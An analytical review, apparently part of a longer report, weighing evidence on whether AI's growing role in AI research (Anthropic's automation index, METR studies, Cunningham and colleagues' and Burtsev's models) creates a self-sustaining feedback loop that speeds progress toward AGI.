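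He also considered whether the horizon trend was starting to curve upward, as it eventually does in his model. He thought this plausible but unlikely, partly because other benchmarks had sped up too, and he had no reason to expect those to curve. That argument doesn't count against AI's help with research, which should raise scores on many benchmarks at once.

Epoch AI's index has so far shown neither the slowdown nor a second acceleration. A later analysis, with scores to September 2026, gives a rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024, close to the earlier figure and well above the old rate of about 8. RL may not have reached its limits. Or the gains from RL may have begun to fade just as AI's help grew, leaving the overall rate about the same. The index cannot distinguish these cases because it measures the combined effect of all the inputs.

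METR's horizon is unlikely to settle the question either. Kokotajlo worried that METR would stop measuring it by 2027, because longer tasks cost far more to build and to test on people. In May 2026 METR warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

### How much AI helps researchers

The best evidence on individual productivity comes from experiments, but it is old. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Joel Becker and colleagues at METR had 16 developers complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

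AI has improved greatly since then, and experts working on familiar projects may gain less than most people, so the slowdown is weak evidence of AI's effect today. The developers' mistake about their own speed is more relevant, because much of the recent evidence is also self-reported. Technical workers in METR's 2026 survey reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times in the survey that Kokotajlo used for his estimate of coding uplift.

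Even an accurate answer would not give the speed of research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude produced more code, human review became the constraint at Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues cite company figures showing that code merged per engineer each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If research had sped up anywhere near that much, the public indices would probably have shown it.

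In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that goes from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated the work using Slack messages and other internal records. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at the level of close collaboration or above. None reached AL5.

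The rise is large, but neither percentage measures the share of work automated, which is the input to a feedback model. If AI fully replaced people on 26% of the work and everyone moved to the rest, the same researchers would get 1.35 times as much done, or ten times as much if it replaced them on 90%. But the work that Claude leads still needs a supervisor, and people do part of the collaborative work themselves, so the true boost is very uncertain from the index alone. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings.

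Counting agents is no more informative. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. But Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that running agents in parallel mainly helps solve many problems faster. On harder problems, the benefit of adding agents often shrinks very quickly and may stop altogether. If AI research depends on such problems, thousands of agents may do the work of far fewer researchers.

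Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, reported no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. Doubling is a high threshold, since AI could make research 50% faster, enough to move an arrival date considerably, without reaching it.

### Whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether progress would keep accelerating if companies added no more people or chips. To answer, they combine the three quantities described earlier. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each grown about threefold a year, so they take the return to research to be 1. Each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient, which takes about 15% more research effort at that return. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least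 15% more productive.

They estimate how much each point adds to productivity by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If AI made almost no difference to productivity at the start of that period and made staff four times as productive by the end, each point added about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4). That is below 15%, even though they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback loop cannot yet sustain acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

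This conclusion depends heavily on a few uncertain numbers. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the higher of the two whole-process estimates, and research inputs still triple, the return to research is about 2.1. Each point then needs to add only about 7% to productivity, so the 9% average would be enough. The average over 16 points could also hide a recent change. If productivity doubled from two to four times its original level over the last five points, each of those points added 15%.

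Lower estimates of AI's help imply a weaker loop. With the 1.4- to 2-fold gains from METR's survey, each point added only 2% to 4%, so the loop would have to be roughly three to seven times stronger. This range overlaps with Naam's estimate in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger, though he stresses the need for better data. In a note on the paper for METR (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill write that the most uncertain link is the effect of more capable AI on the speed of algorithmic progress. They call the calibration very loose and do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

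However, a feedback loop can affect the arrival date even if it doesn't sustain itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, runs a model with and without feedback while keeping its other settings the same. His reproduction number compares how much an improvement in AI boosts later research with how quickly further progress becomes harder. The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next when this number is above 1 and fade when it is below 1.

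| Strength of feedback | Years to AGI | Years saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | – |
| Weak, reproduction number always below 1 | 21.4 | 2.7 |
| Moderate, above 1 for a time | 12.9 | 11.1 |
| Strong, above 1 for a time | 8.4 | 15.6 |

Burtsev chose these strengths for illustration, so the savings are not forecasts. But in the second row, feedback too weak to sustain itself still saves more than two and a half years, so neither Cunningham and colleagues' result nor Naam's shows that a threshold model is good enough.

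### The acceleration inside Anthropic

METR's report on Anthropic is newer and more direct. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR used Anthropic's own capability measure and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration of late 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

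If progress is now twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times its old pace, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is less than a doubling, so the report doesn't necessarily contradict the finding in the Opus 5.5 system card. But double counting is a much larger risk with this speedup than with Kwa's figures for January. A feedback model that treated Anthropic's current pace as the work of people alone would start about two-thirds too fast.

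The evidence for the 80% is weaker than the evidence against training compute as the cause. Ruling out training compute leaves other possible causes, including more staff, better data and more compute for experiments, and the 80% is presented as a guess. The result also comes from a single company. Epoch AI's public index, which covers all companies' models, showed no similar acceleration up to September 2026, although it could miss improvements in unreleased models.

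Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, reports that Anthropic acknowledged its pace could be twice that of 2024 and 2025. This adds little independent support, since METR worked from Anthropic's data. Zvi thinks METR's report should not have changed many minds, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described similar progress. He is right that the claim was not new, but METR's comparison with training compute removes one of the main alternative explanations, which the companies' statements did not.

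Noahpinion also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it now takes more research spending. Rising budgets could explain both findings without any help from AI, and so could a feedback loop with diminishing returns, in which AI does more of the research while the remaining discoveries become harder.

### Predictions that separate the two structures

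Faster growth can therefore occur under either structure. A feedback model differs in that growth depends on what AI can already do, even after accounting for the people and chips that companies would have had anyway.

| Observation | Threshold model | Feedback model |
|---|---|---|
| Software progress compared with growth in human research and preset compute | The relationship stays the same or weakens as research gets harder | Progress pulls ahead as the automated share rises |
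| Hiring and chip purchases slow down | Progress slows in step, after a lag | Rising automation offsets part of the slowdown |
| Two companies have similar staff and compute, but one has better AI for internal use | They progress at similar rates | The company with better AI progresses faster |
| A company stops its researchers from using AI | Progress continues at the same rate | Progress slows |

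To turn the first row into a calculation, suppose a company's human researchers and experiment compute together grow threefold a year, and that before AI was useful, that growth produced a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms. If inputs still grow threefold but algorithms now improve fivefold, progress is 46% faster than the old relationship implies (the ratio of the logarithms of 5 and 3). A new training method could produce the same excess. AI's help becomes the better explanation if the excess keeps growing as the automated share rises, and if it is largest at the companies that have automated most.

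The compute that runs AI researchers must not count as an ordinary input in this calculation, since companies buy it because AI is useful. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If an analyst adds this spending to preset inputs, total inputs rise along with progress, and the feedback loop disappears from the results.

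Two years of data may be too few, even with good accounting. In Burtsev's model, an extra improvement can grow by at most a factor of the reproduction number in each development cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.1 and a six-month cycle, it grows by at most 21% a year, which would be hard to see in noisy benchmark scores. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. Data from before 2025 offer little help because AI did so little research then, which is why Kwa thinks testing his model on those years is probably infeasible.

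Early acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can check results easily, such as in making code run faster. AI could then speed up progress on coding benchmarks without doing the same for the other cognitive tasks in the FTM's milestone. Or it could perfect one part of training until a part it cannot improve limits the whole process, and the growth spurt would end before the requirement is reached.

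### Better measurements

The effect of more capable AI on the whole research process is still unmeasured. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomized trial to measure what researchers gain from an additional point of capability, which the survey of Anthropic's staff cannot isolate. A company could, for example, randomly assign comparable teams an older or a newer model, keep their compute equal and compare the improvements they find over several months. The trial would be expensive, and teams might share their results, which would make the difference look too small.

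Companies could also give teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute to find out how well labour and compute substitute for each other. Asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would take less effort. Kwa suggests repeating studies of AI's effect on productivity over time, and testing older models on work that people now give to newer ones.

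Some of the most useful figures already exist in companies' accounts. Cunningham and colleagues ask for figures on the compute used to train models since 2024, and on how research spending is divided among staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers. They found no public data on the last of these shares. Without that data, nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the recent growth in research effort came from AI.

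Companies' own reports are weak evidence even when honest. Staff can misjudge their own speed, as the developers in METR's trial did. A company also chooses which measures to publish and how to define them, and it may gain from appearing either far ahead or safely in control. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations, with access to systems and data similar to what its employees have. This would let them check the ratings behind the automation index and compare the speed of research with the staff and compute used.
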